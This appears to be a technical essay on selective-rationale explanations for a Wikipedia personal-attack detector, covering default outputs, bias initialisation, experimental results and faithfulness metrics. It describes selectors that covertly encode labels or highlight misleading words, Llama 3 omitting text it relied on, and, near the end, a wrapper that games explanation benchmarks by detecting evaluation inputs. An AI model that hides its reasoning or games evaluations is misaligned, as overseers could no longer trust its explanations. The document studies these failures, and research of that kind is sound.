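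The calculation also treats the word penalty as a count of the selected words. Carton and colleagues write it as a norm of the mask, which could mean the square root of that count. The square root would leave the penalty for a single word unchanged but lower it for longer selections.

A more important assumption is that the target is exactly 0. If three in ten annotators saw an attack, the target is 0.3. An empty rationale then has an error of 0.04 with a default of 0.5, and 0.0625 with a default of 0.05, so the model with the lower default can reduce its error more by highlighting something. The two defaults have the same error at a target of 0.275, and above that the 0.5 default has the lower error.

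For a clear attack with a target of 1, an empty rationale has an error of 0.9025 under the low default and 0.25 under the high one. Lowering the default therefore shifts the pressure to highlight away from harmless comments and towards attacks. The effect on highlights within attacks is hard to predict. Reaching an output of 0.90 takes 5.14 units of evidence from a default of 0.05, but only 2.20 from a default of 0.5. The selector might add more words to supply the extra evidence, and these could be further insults or only neighbouring words. But the predictor could also learn to give the same words more weight, and the highlights might then not change.

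Finally, the calculation ranks possible masks, but training has to find good ones by random sampling. Carton and colleagues drew only one mask per comment in each pass through the data. A disadvantage of 0.0005 is tiny beside errors of 0.25 or 0.9, so a trained selector may well keep some highlights even though dropping them would score slightly better. The comparison also holds b fixed, although training normally adjusts it.

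### What the default output is not

Carton and colleagues call the default the model's "null hypothesis", a term most readers will associate with significance tests. In such a test, a researcher calculates how probable a result at least as extreme as the observed one would be if the null hypothesis were true, and often rejects the hypothesis when that probability is below 0.05. The attack detector's 0.05 is a predicted output and is unrelated to that threshold.

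Good gives an example in which the two ways of thinking lead to opposite conclusions. An urn contains 100 balls, some black and some white, and the null hypothesis is that there are 50 of each. In 90,000 draws, with the ball returned each time, 45,300 are black. A significance test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level. But the closest alternative with more black balls is an urn with 51, and the result favours the null hypothesis over that alternative by about 400 to 1. Adding evidence to a default compares the null hypothesis with a rival, which a significance test doesn't do. Elsewhere in the survey, Good wonders whether to define a null hypothesis as what one would accept without any experimental results, a definition that suits the default output well.

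The default also differs from the base rate, the share of comments that are attacks, though the two are easy to confuse. Wulczyn and colleagues counted a comment as an attack if most of its annotators did. Attacks made up 0.9% of a random sample of Wikipedia comments, 16.9% of comments that blocked users had written around the time of a block, and 11.7% of the two sets together. None of these rates matches the default of 5%, and the right base rate depends on which comments are being considered.

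The best default can also differ from the base rate because an empty rationale is a sign that the comment contains no attack. The selector reads the whole comment before it leaves the rationale empty. Under squared error, the best default is the average target of the comments whose rationales are left empty. If most of those comments are harmless, that average will be below the base rate.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues calculate the total weight of evidence for logistic regression by subtracting the base-rate log-odds from the output log-odds. For the attack detector, which has a base rate of 11.7%, an output of 0.05 has a weight of about −0.92. The default already reflects the missing insults, but the highlights can't show this. It may be difficult to explain to users. When Alvarez-Melis and colleagues taught ten machine learning practitioners to use a tool that displayed prior probabilities,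 seven struggled with the concept.

Researchers feed a model a baseline input, such as a blank image, to stand in for "no information". The default output is the number the model produces from it. Choosing the input doesn't let researchers choose the output, and different blank inputs can produce different outputs. Carton and colleagues instead set the default output directly.

Training can still push an ordinary classifier's output on a blank input towards the base rate. In *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026), an image classifier's output on a baseline image comes to reflect the class proportions in its training data. This match disappears when the researchers remove the bias term. A designer who sets the bias by hand can choose a different value.

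Unlike the default, the decision threshold, which is the score above which a system labels a comment an attack, has no effect on the highlights. Carton and colleagues used 0.5 when they measured accuracy. Wulczyn and colleagues chose 0.425 after training, so that wrongly flagged comments and missed attacks would cancel out in their estimates of how common attacks are. Suppose the highlighted words add 2.80 to a bias of −2.94, giving an output of 0.46. With the same highlighted words and the same score, the comment counts as an attack at a threshold of 0.425 but not at 0.5.

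### Setting the bias once or for good

Carton and colleagues tried two ways to give a model a default of 0.05. They either initialised b at −2.94 and let training change it, or kept b fixed at that value.

Whether the bias is fixed or only initialised affects what the explanation means. If the bias is fixed and the model has no other constants, the designer knows that every rationale describes a departure from 0.05. An initialised bias may drift during training, so a user who wants to know the alternative has to check the trained model, but training can also correct a poor initial choice.

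In principle, training should find a good bias b whatever its starting value. For example, when the default is too high, a harmless comment with an empty rationale pushes b down. Carton and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that the starting value affected their model even late in training.

This may happen because the selector and predictor learn from each other's early mistakes. Suppose b starts at 0 and the selector begins to highlight "thanks" in harmless comments. The predictor learns that "thanks" means a low score, which rewards the selector for choosing it again. Once these comments score 0.05, they push b down only about a fiftieth as hard as they did at 0.5. The default can then stay too high because the model already gives these comments low scores without a lower default.

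*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) illustrates this kind of trap with a choice between two sentences, one more informative than the other. The selector and predictor each score −1 if the selector picks the more informative sentence and the predictor has learned to use it, and −2 if both have settled on the other sentence. If only one then switches to the more informative sentence, the scores fall to −10 or −20, so neither can improve its score by switching alone. The paper also proves that the basic training objective tends to create such traps. Its analysis doesn't cover bias terms or empty rationales, so applying it to the default is a conjecture.

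The conjecture that interlocking explains why the starting bias matters can be tested. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, argue that earlier remedies only reduced interlocking, and they avoid it by training the selector and predictor separately. If the conjecture is right, the starting bias should matter less in a model trained this way.

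Work on ordinary classifiers offers another explanation, which doesn't involve a selector. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019) warns that starting with b = 0 can make training unstable, because every class begins with a probability near 0.5 and the initial loss is huge. It recommends starting at b = −ln((1 − π)/π), where π is one divided by the number of classes. This equals logit(π), which is −2.94 for 20 classes. The paper also exempts b from weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights towards 0 during training. In an attack detector, weight decay on the bias would pull the default back towards 0.5.

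*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) reports preliminary experiments in which shifting the output bias affected how well networks learned from data with one example of the rare class for every 10 or 47 others. How long an initial bias lasts depends on the loss function. In *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025), the widely used cross-entropy loss quickly corrected an initial imbalance, while a loss that gave too little signal for improbable classes let the initially favoured class dominate.

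Carton and colleagues used squared error, which is relatively slow to correct a confident mistake. When the output is 0.05 and the target is 1, the slope of the squared error with respect to the total before the sigmoid has a size of 0.09, compared with 0.95 for cross-entropy. With a default of 0.001, the squared-error slope would be only 0.002. A default very close to 0 would remove almost every reason to highlight harmless comments, but it would also make attacks much harder to learn.

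## The 2018 experiment on personal attacks

Carton and colleagues tested a default of 0.05 on comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles and each other. Their training labels came from Wulczyn and colleagues' dataset of 115,737 comments, each judged by at least ten online workers. The dataset has a fixed split, and *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (2017) reports that the training set contains 69,526 comments.

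### The students' highlights

Labels for whole comments can't show whether a model highlights the right words. Carton and colleagues therefore asked 40 undergraduates to highlight the personal attacks in 1,089 comments from outside the training set. About four students read each comment, and a word counted as part of an attack if most of them had marked it. The researchers tuned their models on 549 of these comments and tested them on the other 540.

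The students often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, was 0.53 for whole comments and 0.41 for individual words. They disagreed partly over small words such as articles. They also tended to mark whole phrases where one or two words might have been enough, which lowers the recall of any model that learns to select fewer words.

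Attacks are much more common in this sample than in the training data. Comments with several attacks made up 29% of those with at least one and 13% of the whole sample, so about 45% of the comments contained an attack, compared with 11.7% of the full dataset. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) later reported that the students' marks cover about 35% of the words in attacking comments and less than 5% in the others. A model that highlights words in harmless comments would therefore probably have lower precision on ordinary Wikipedia traffic than in this test.

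### Three versions of the model

Carton and colleagues compared three versions of the two-network model. The first was the 2016 design, with its starting default of about 0.5. The second changed only the default, to 0.05. The third kept the 0.05 default and added a second predictor, which looked for attacks the selector had left out.

The table includes two simpler methods. One highlights any word with a large enough weight in a logistic regression. The other, LIME, probes a trained classifier. The last row compares each student with the majority of the other students who read the same comment.

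| | Word precision | Word recall | Word F1 | Phrase precision | Phrase recall | Phrase F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Original model | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Default of 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Default of 0.05 and second predictor | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
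| Average student | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The phrase scores are more lenient, because a marked phrase counts as found if the model highlighted any part of it.

Lowering the default raised word precision from 0.38 to 0.48. A model can get high precision by highlighting very little, as the logistic regression did when it picked out only the plainest insults. With the lower default, the model highlighted a quarter fewer words, but nearly all of the reduction was in words that the students hadn't marked. For every 100 words that the students marked, the original model highlighted about 52 of them and 85 others, while the model with the lower default highlighted 49 of them and 53 others.

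The calculation for harmless comments predicts this pattern. It also predicts which comments should lose their unwanted highlights, but we can't check that because Carton and colleagues don't give separate scores for harmless comments and attacks. Still, phrase precision rose with no loss of phrase recall, which suggests that whole stray phrases disappeared.

The predictions hardly changed. All three versions had an accuracy of 0.95, the same as a recurrent classifier that read every word, though always answering "not an attack" would already be right about 88% of the time. The F1 for detecting attacks, which is harder to inflate this way, was 0.77 for all three, and the mean squared error was 0.021, 0.020 and 0.021.

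The tuning makes it less likely that the lower default simply made the selector stricter, which a higher penalty per word could also have done. Carton and colleagues tried seven word penalties and three weights on breaks, chose the pair that gave the original model its best F1 on the tuning comments, and kept that pair when they lowered the default. However, the weight they chose for breaks was the largest of the three, so a larger one might have helped the original model.

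Carton and colleagues report that both new versions differ significantly from the original on McNemar's test. This test compares two sets of decisions about the same items, so it doesn't measure how much the results would vary if they retrained each model from a different random start. That variation could be substantial because REINFORCE is a noisy training method.

### What the second predictor does

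A selector that wants the shortest sufficient rationale has no reason to highlight a second insult if the first already gives the right output. Carton and colleagues wanted moderators to see every attack, so they trained a second predictor, f₂, on the words left out of the rationale. They then added a fourth term to the selector's loss:

λ₃ × [f₂(x, 1 − z) − f₂(x, 0)]²

Here 1 − z is the reversed mask, which passes on only the unselected words, and f₂(x, 0) is the second predictor's default output. The term is zero when the unselected words leave the second predictor's output at that default, and it grows as they move the output away from it.

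Suppose the selector highlights "moron" but leaves "jerk" in the middle of the remaining text, and the second predictor's output rises from a default of 0.05 to 0.60. With λ₃ set to 1, as in the experiment, this adds 0.55², or about 0.30, to the loss. Highlighting "jerk" adds only 0.0075 under this version's penalties, so the selector should include it.

The second predictor could classify comments by their missing words instead of the words that remained. If the selector removes words mainly from attacks, a comment with missing words is probably an attack, whatever the remaining words are. Carton and colleagues prevented this by swapping masks during the second predictor's training. They ordered each batch of comments by label and gave about half of them the mask of the comment at the opposite end of the order. Harmless comments then had missing words too, so missing words no longer signaled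 an attack.

With the second predictor, recall rose from 0.49 to 0.58 and precision stayed at 0.48. This comparison is harder to interpret than the first because Carton and colleagues also raised the penalty per word from 0.0006 to 0.0015. A higher penalty would normally reduce recall, so the second predictor probably caused the increase, but the penalty may have helped keep precision from falling.

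This term uses a default, but *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), which independently arrived at the idea of an opponent that reads the leftover words, does not. Its selector is trained to make the opponent's error exceed the main predictor's by a set margin. If the selector highlights nothing in a harmless comment, the opponent reads the whole comment and correctly predicts "harmless". The margin is not met, so training pushes the selector to highlight something. In the 2018 version, the same comment adds little to the loss as long as its words leave the second predictor near its default.

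Carton and colleagues were surprised that recall was already 0.52 without the second predictor. To find out why, they took rationales with several separate phrases, removed one phrase at a time, and recalculated the loss. In the version with the lower default and no second predictor, removing a phrase lowered the loss 65% of the time. But removal raised the loss on average, because the other 35% of phrases mattered a great deal. The selector seems to include extra phrases to avoid missing an important one. With the second predictor, the share of unnecessary phrases fell to 47%.

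### The training curves

Carton and colleagues also tracked the loss and the F1 on the tuning comments during training. The model reached a lower loss and a higher F1 than the original, both when they only initialised the bias at −2.94 and when they kept it fixed there.

It is still puzzling that the starting value matters for so long, since training can change it. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) add to the puzzle in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, which shows that networks tend to learn the average label before they respond to differences between inputs. They proved this for a simple class of networks with bias terms, and observed it in image classifiers and in people learning to sort items into categories. An attack detector that starts at 0.5 should therefore soon give most comments a much lower score.

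But it can do so without lowering its default much. Rubruck and colleagues also found that networks without bias terms can learn the average label first, if their inputs have enough in common. A predictor that always receives some words can lower its scores through the weights on its state as well as its bias, b.

Suppose the state consists of 100 numbers, all about 0.3 for a typical comment, and the weights and b start near 0. If a step of ordinary gradient descent changes b by d, it changes each weight by 0.3d. The total before the sigmoid then changes by

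d × (1 + 100 × 0.3²) = 10d

Lowering the total from 0 to −2 therefore moves b only to −0.2. The model now gives a typical comment a score of 0.12, but its output for an empty rationale is still 0.45.

Early training would rarely correct that default, because a selector that keeps each word with probability one half will almost never leave a 50-word comment empty. Later in training the selector could produce an empty rationale, but it learns to avoid this because the resulting prediction is still poor. This account is a conjecture, like the one about interlocking, but it is easy to check by running the original model on a fully masked comment at several points in training.

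### "Why not", or easier training?

Carton and colleagues interpret their result contrastively, arguing that explaining "why" really means explaining "why not". On this reading, the highlights became more precise because the lower default made the question more precise.

A year earlier, Lin, Goyal and colleagues had used the same adjustment in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017), for a reason unrelated to explanation. They trained a network to find objects in photographs by checking about 100,000 locations in each one, nearly all of which contain only background. If every location starts with a 0.5 probability of containing an object, each background location has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69, and the total is about 69,000.

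Lin and colleagues instead set the last layer's bias to logit(0.01), or −4.60, so that every location started with a probability of 0.01. This reduced the loss from the background to about 1,000. Training quickly failed without this change, but the network that used it reached an average precision of 30.2 out of 100 on a standard test. The exact starting probability made little difference.

The attack data are also unbalanced, with a share of attacks much closer to 0.05 than to 0.5, so the lower default may have helped only because it gave training a better start.

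The training curves show that this must be at least partly right. Any solution the model could reach with b held at −2.94 is also available when b is free to change. So if the original model ended with a higher loss on its training comments, it had reached a worse solution than the best one available. (On new comments, a fixed bias could also lower the loss by reducing overfitting.) The same reasoning applies to the version that only started at −2.94, because it had exactly the same solutions available as the original.

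But unbalanced data doesn't explain why the highlights improved and the predictions didn't. The object detector failed to train without its low starting bias, but the original attack detector trained well enough to match a classifier that read every word. Its data was also far less unbalanced, with roughly one attack in nine comments, whereas Lin and colleagues mention ratios of one object to a thousand background locations. The original model highlighted the wrong words, and the cost calculation explains why a default of 0.5 would cause that error.

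Both explanations can therefore be true. A low starting bias may steer training away from solutions in which the selector highlights words in harmless comments. This supports the claim that a model should give the right output when there is nothing to highlight, which is more modest than the claim that "why" is "why not". The contrastive reading also implies that a different alternative should produce different highlights. The experiment couldn't test this, because Carton and colleagues chose only one default value, 0.05.

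### Experiments that could separate the two

Trying a range of defaults would be an obvious next step, but the results might be hard to interpret on these data. The best default should be near the average label if the aim is to give training a good start, and near 0 if the aim is to represent a comment without attacks. Because attacks make up 11.7% of the dataset, these two predictions are close, and the result may not be sensitive to such a small difference.

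Training on equal numbers of attacks and harmless comments would test whether a default of 0.05 improves precision because the data are unbalanced. A default of 0.5 would then be close to the average label, and a low starting bias would no longer correct an imbalance, but a comment without an attack should still score near 0. If a default of 0.05 still improved precision, unbalanced data could not be the reason.

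A second experiment could vary the starting bias and the default independently. The researchers would replace the model's output with a fixed number whenever the rationale is empty, whatever the value of b.

| Starting bias | Output for an empty rationale | Prediction if the start matters | Prediction if the default matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | No gain | No gain |
| −2.94 | 0.5 | Gain | No gain |
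| 0 | 0.05 | No gain | Gain |
| −2.94 | 0.05 | Gain | Gain |

In the second row, the selector could avoid the fixed output of 0.5 by highlighting a single uninformative word in each harmless comment, for a penalty of at most 0.0030. Many such highlights would be good evidence that the output for an empty rationale determines what the model selects.

Neither experiment would show whether the idea works elsewhere. Carton and colleagues used one dataset and one kind of network. They mention beer reviews as a task without a natural default, but they didn't test any task of that kind.

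### Later evidence

No one appears to have published a replication of the bias experiment with transformers. The closest evidence comes from Carton, Rathore and Tan, who trained RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, on the same Wikipedia comments. It learned to answer "no attack" on an empty input without anyone setting its bias, so a transformer might gain less from having its default set by hand. But RoBERTa was trained on full comments, without a selector that could have interfered with its default.

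The 2018 result may also depend on how the training objective treats length. Carton and colleagues penalised every selected word, so an empty rationale had the lowest length penalty. Yuan and colleagues, who adapted the two-network design to BERT, penalise the distance between the share of words selected and a target share. An empty rationale is then penalised too, so lowering the default might not be enough to make the selector select no words in a harmless comment.

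*MUTEX* (2026), on finding toxic passages in Urdu, includes a model suitable for a replication. Its selector and predictor learn from sentence labels, with a penalty on the number of selected words. The model reached an F1 of 53.8%, 6.2% below models trained on marked passages. The 2018 scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *ToxiTrace* (2026), both language models and a specially trained RoBERTa found toxic passages in Chinese text much more accurately than LIME and other older methods.

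In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) tested whether such highlights help people. They showed the 2018 model, with its second predictor, to 480 online workers. Each worker read 48 comments and estimated what share of other people would find each one toxic, choosing among four ranges. The researchers deliberately included many comments that the model got wrong, so that good explanations could expose its mistakes.

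Workers without any help chose the right range 54.4% of the time, compared with 51.4% for those who saw only the highlights, 52.5% for those who saw only the model's prediction, and 52.4% for those who saw both. None of these differences was statistically significant. Highlights shown without a prediction did change the kind of mistake people made. They raised the rate of missed toxic comments from 27.6% to 35.3% and lowered the rate of false alarms from 17.9% to 13.3%, perhaps because readers paid less attention to the text that the model had left unmarked. When workers did see a prediction, adding highlights cut the average time per comment from 11.9 to 10.0 seconds.

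## When highlighting nothing counts as an explanation

With a default output of 0.05, the 2018 attack detector can classify "Thanks for the edit, I'll look at it tomorrow" as harmless without highlighting a word. Most Wikipedia comments are harmless, so the detector's users would most often see an empty rationale. Researchers disagree about whether such a rationale explains anything.

The usual argument for two-network models, which Brinner and Zarrieß restate, is that the selected words must have been responsible for the output. An empty rationale has no selected words. The output then depends on the comment only through the selector's decision to mask all of it, and the user can't see how that decision was made.

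### How a selector can decide the case

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, treat this as one of several ways highlights can mislead. They call a highlight a "Trojan explanation" if it conveys information in a way the reader wouldn't expect. For example, a selector might highlight the beginning of a text for one label and the end for another. In what they call "the default class", the selector leaves out the evidence for every other label, and the predictor predicts the one that remains.

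They are concerned with what people can do with a highlight. Someone who disputes an output can normally object to the highlighted words or to the omission of others. If an editor reports a comment and the model classifies it as not an attack, there are no highlighted words to object to, and the editor can't tell whether the selector missed the offending phrase or processed it and left it out. An engineer tracing a missed attack is better off, because an empty rationale shows that the selector caused the error by passing no words to the predictor.

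Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a "dominant selector", which makes a decision based on one part of the text and then highlights another part that will lead the predictor to the same answer. In their invented film review, the writer found a movie about the history of Iran interesting and was disappointed only that it was so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. It has also learned to imitate human highlights, and people avoid giving a country as their reason. It therefore decides on "negative" because of "Iran" but highlights "disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the output, yet a reader would conclude that the model had just given too much weight to "disappointed".

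A low default makes this easier because the selector doesn't have to find a plausible word to highlight. Suppose it has learned that comments beginning with "Thanks" are rarely attacks. It could leave the rationale empty for all of them. The user couldn't tell that the polite opening had determined the prediction, since a selector that had checked every phrase and found no insult would produce the same empty rationale.

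To check whether trained selectors' masks reveal the model's output, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate recurrent network to predict that output from the mask alone, without any words. They tested the 2016 design and some later ones, including FRESH, which trains the selector and the predictor one after the other instead of together. The table shows the percentage of outputs that the network predicted correctly.

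| Texts | Chance | 2016 design | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
| Product reviews (Elec) | 50.0 | 60.8 | 58.4 |
| News in four categories (AG News) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
| Clinical trial reports (Evidence Inference) | 33.3 | 33.5 | 38.9 |

A second test used counts of the punctuation marks, capital letters and words in the highlighted text. A classifier given these counts predicted the 2016 model's outputs on IMDB with 57.8% accuracy, compared with 51.2% when given the same kinds of counts for the full reviews.

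Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the mask test doesn't prove that the predictor uses the signal. It also doesn't prove that the signal is a code. A mask shows how long a text is and how much of it the selector highlighted, so if negative reviews are longer than positive ones, even a selector that uses no code will produce different masks for the two. The comparison with chance also assumes that the model gives each label equally often. If it answers "positive" 60% of the time, always guessing "positive" will predict 60% of its outputs without the mask.

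The test would be even less informative for an attack detector. An empty mask always produces the default, so a network that answered "no attack" for empty masks and "attack" for all others would probably be right most of the time, regardless of how well the selector had processed the comments. Jacovi and Goldberg used mostly sentiment and topic datasets and didn't test a task in which one label means that something is absent.

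### Selections that encode the label

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed how far such signalling can go. They used L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor together, to recognise handwritten digits from one pixel per image. The predictor was right 96.0% of the time, far more often than one pixel's value could allow. The selector had recognised the digit from the whole image, and the position of the pixel it chose gave the predictor the answer.

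Jethani and colleagues also built an evaluator, EVAL-X, by training a new predictor on randomly chosen pixels so that it couldn't learn the selector's code. Given the pixels L2X chose, EVAL-X was right 11.4% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

They proved that the training objective can reward such codes. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and the penalty always rises with the number of features selected, then the best solution selects one feature or none for each input. Another jointly trained model in their experiments signalled the digits 1 and 7 by selecting few or no pixels, although no digit is a natural default.

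With two labels, the code with the lowest penalty highlights one arbitrary word in every attack and nothing in other comments. Under the 2018 penalties, highlighting the first word would add a penalty of 0.0018 for each attack and none for harmless comments. The predictor in that model can't tell where a word stood in the comment, but to use this code it only has to detect whether any word is highlighted. Carton, Mei and Resnick's model evidently didn't learn this code, because it found 49% of the marked words, and one arbitrary word per attack would have matched far fewer. But without the second predictor, nothing in the objective ruled the code out.

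Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, made the idea precise. Let v be a set of positions in the text, a the words in those positions, and E an indicator that equals 1 when the selector chooses exactly v. The selector encodes the label y if, for some selections that occur in practice,

P(y | words at v = a, E = 1) ≠ P(y | words at v = a)

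The left side uses the words and the fact that the selector chose them, while the right side uses only the words. If the two differ, the choice itself carried information. In one of the paper's examples, a program highlights a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it isn't. Neither is a symptom, but anyone who knows this rule can infer the diagnosis from which one is highlighted.

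When the selection is empty, there are no words, so the right side of the definition is the base rate of attacks, which is 11.7% in Wulczyn and colleagues' data. The left side is the share of attacks among the comments that the selector leaves empty. If the detector works, that share is well below 11.7%, so its empty rationales encode the label. To avoid encoding it, they would have to give no clue to whether the comment was an attack.

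Puli and colleagues also propose a score, STRIPE-X, because EVAL-X can rank an encoding selection above a non-encoding one when the selector may choose only a few features. STRIPE-X subtracts from the EVAL-X score a penalty for the information that the choice of features adds about the label. With a large enough penalty, it would rank a perfect attack detector that uses empty rationales below a program that highlights the third word of every comment, because the program's highlights, though useless, don't encode anything.

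Similarly, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) prove in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* that a selector leaks no information only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values of the selected features. An empty selection has no such values, so its probability must be the same for every input. Their example has two independent features, each 0 or 1, and a label equal to the sum of the two.

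| First feature | Second feature | What the selector reveals | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The first is 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | The second is 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | The second is 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

A predictor that has learned the selector's pattern of choices gets every label right from at most one feature, although computing the sum from the feature values takes both. In the last row, the predictor can infer from the empty selection alone that the label is 0.

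Oosterhuis and colleagues also designed a selector that provably can't leak. It starts with everything masked and reveals features step by step, basing each decision only on what it has already revealed, so it makes its first choice without seeing any of the input. It never hides a feature it has revealed. This selector couldn't highlight nothing on the grounds that a comment contained no insult, because it would have to read the words to know that, and every word it reads becomes part of the rationale. If an insult could occur anywhere, the selector would have to reveal the whole comment to establish that there was none. The rationale would then accurately record what the model had read, but a moderator would learn nothing from it.

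### What an empty highlight asserts

A defender of empty highlights can argue from the meaning of the labels. "Attack" means that the comment contains at least one attack, so a single phrase can prove that the label is correct. Proving that a comment is harmless requires reading all of it, because even a friendly word like "Thanks" can appear in "Thanks for the edit, but you are a complete moron". A harmless comment differs from an attack by lacking an attacking phrase, and a highlight can't mark a phrase that isn't there.

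Human annotators do the same. Carton, Rathore and Tan note that the students' evidence for "no attack" is the absence of highlights. This is weaker support than it may seem, because the students had been told to highlight attacks. Nobody asked them whether a comment without highlights would satisfy someone who wanted to know why the model had classified it as "no attack".

An empty highlight implies that nothing in the comment is an attack. Readers can check this claim, and one overlooked insult would refute it. They have to read the whole comment, which takes longer than checking a highlighted phrase, but the comments in this dataset average only about 50 words.

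Jacovi and Goldberg's definition allows this defence, because whether a highlight is a Trojan explanation depends on what its reader expects. A moderator who knows that highlights mark attacks will read an empty highlight correctly. The defence would not work for a film review classifier that highlighted nothing in negative reviews, because readers expect a negative review to contain criticism.

The defence works if an empty highlight is meant to describe the comment, but not if it is meant to explain how the model reached its output. Puli and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse explaining data with explaining a model. A good detector should highlight nothing in the comment "He called me a moron, and I'd like an apology", because the comment contains no attack. But the detector probably needed the words "He called me" to dismiss "moron", and the empty highlight doesn't show this.

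Puli and colleagues found a similar omission in Llama 3, a language model since replaced by newer ones. They gave it short reviews whose first sentence used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film. The second sentence was either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. The model had to predict the sentiment about the film and select all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective applied to the film.

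Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, argue that a rationale isn't an explanation unless people understand how the selector chose it, which they found is difficult. They replaced single words in film reviews with close synonyms and kept only the cases where the prediction stayed the same. The highlights of a 2016-style model still changed in about 23% of these cases, and those of a more accurate successor in about 34%. Graduate students with a background in machine learning then saw ten examples of a model's choices and tried to match highlights to original and altered sentences. They got 45 out of 80 right, about what guessing would give.

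An engineer can check an attack detector more directly by inserting an insult into a harmless comment to see whether a highlight appears, or by deleting "Thanks" to see whether the rationale stays empty. If the selector behaves as expected across many comments, moderators are probably interpreting its empty rationales correctly.

### Scoring an empty rationale

Without human marks, researchers often score a rationale by running the classifier on parts of the text. Sufficiency measures how well the rationale alone preserves the prediction, and comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction drops without it. Let p(full) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label when it reads the whole text. Carton, Rathore and Tan define the scores as

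sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(rationale only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full) − p(text without rationale))

A good rationale should have sufficiency close to 1 and high comprehensiveness. In one example, annotators highlighted nothing in the comment "makes sense . have a good one .", and the model predicted "no attack". The empty rationale looks almost perfect on sufficiency (0.971) but worthless on comprehensiveness (0.0).

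For an empty rationale, neither comprehensiveness nor sufficiency shows whether the comment contains anything worth highlighting. Removing an empty rationale leaves the text unchanged, so its comprehensiveness is always 0. Its sufficiency depends only on how far the full-text output is from the default. If a detector gives a comment a 0.99 probability of "no attack", an empty rationale has a sufficiency of 0.96 when the default probability of an attack is 0.05, but only 0.51 when that default is 0.5. A designer could therefore raise sufficiency just by changing the model's bias term.

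When a text is an attack, low comprehensiveness can mean that the rationale left something out. In another example, annotators marked one insult and missed a second. The rationale's comprehensiveness was only 0.001, because the model could make the same prediction from the remaining insult.

Carton, Rathore and Tan correct for the default with what they call the null difference, the change in output between no words and the full text:

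null difference = max(0, p(full) − p(no words))

normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency − sufficiency of an empty rationale) / null difference

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

Both normalised scores are limited to the range from 0 to 1. The invented figures below are for a detector with a default attack probability of 0.05, meaning that it gives "no attack" a probability of 0.95 when it sees no words. The null difference is 0.04 for the harmless comment and 0.85 for the attack.

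| | Harmless, nothing highlighted | Harmless, "Thanks" highlighted | Attack, "complete moron" highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(full) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| p(rationale only) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| p(text without rationale) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Sufficiency | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

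Normalising removes the misleadingly high 0.96, but it uses the empty rationale as the zero point of the scale. Every empty rationale therefore scores 0 on both measures, so the scores can't settle whether an empty rationale explains anything. Normalising also rates "Thanks" well above the empty rationale that human annotators would give. A small null difference also magnifies noise. In the harmless comment, a shift of 0.01 in p(rationale only) changes the normalised sufficiency by 0.25.

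The correction is more useful for comparing labels. When Carton, Rathore and Tan scored human rationales with RoBERTa, the rationales for harmless comments contained very few words but at first had higher sufficiency than those for attacks. After normalisation, their sufficiency was much lower than that of the attack rationales, and they were barely more informative than no words at all. In FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, normalisation evened out the difference in comprehensiveness between supported and refuted claims, so that difference came from the model's bias towards one answer. Similar gaps in film reviews and a reading comprehension dataset remained after normalisation, so bias couldn't explain them.

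Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, give a broader reason to distrust these scores. They gave a classifier an extra program that recognises whether an input is a full text, only the highlighted words (the rationale), or the text without them. The program keeps the classifier's output for full texts and replaces its output for the other two with extreme probabilities. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based highlights from 0.18 to 0.89, while accuracy stayed the same and the highlights barely changed. The score for random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any method they tested had scored without the extra program.

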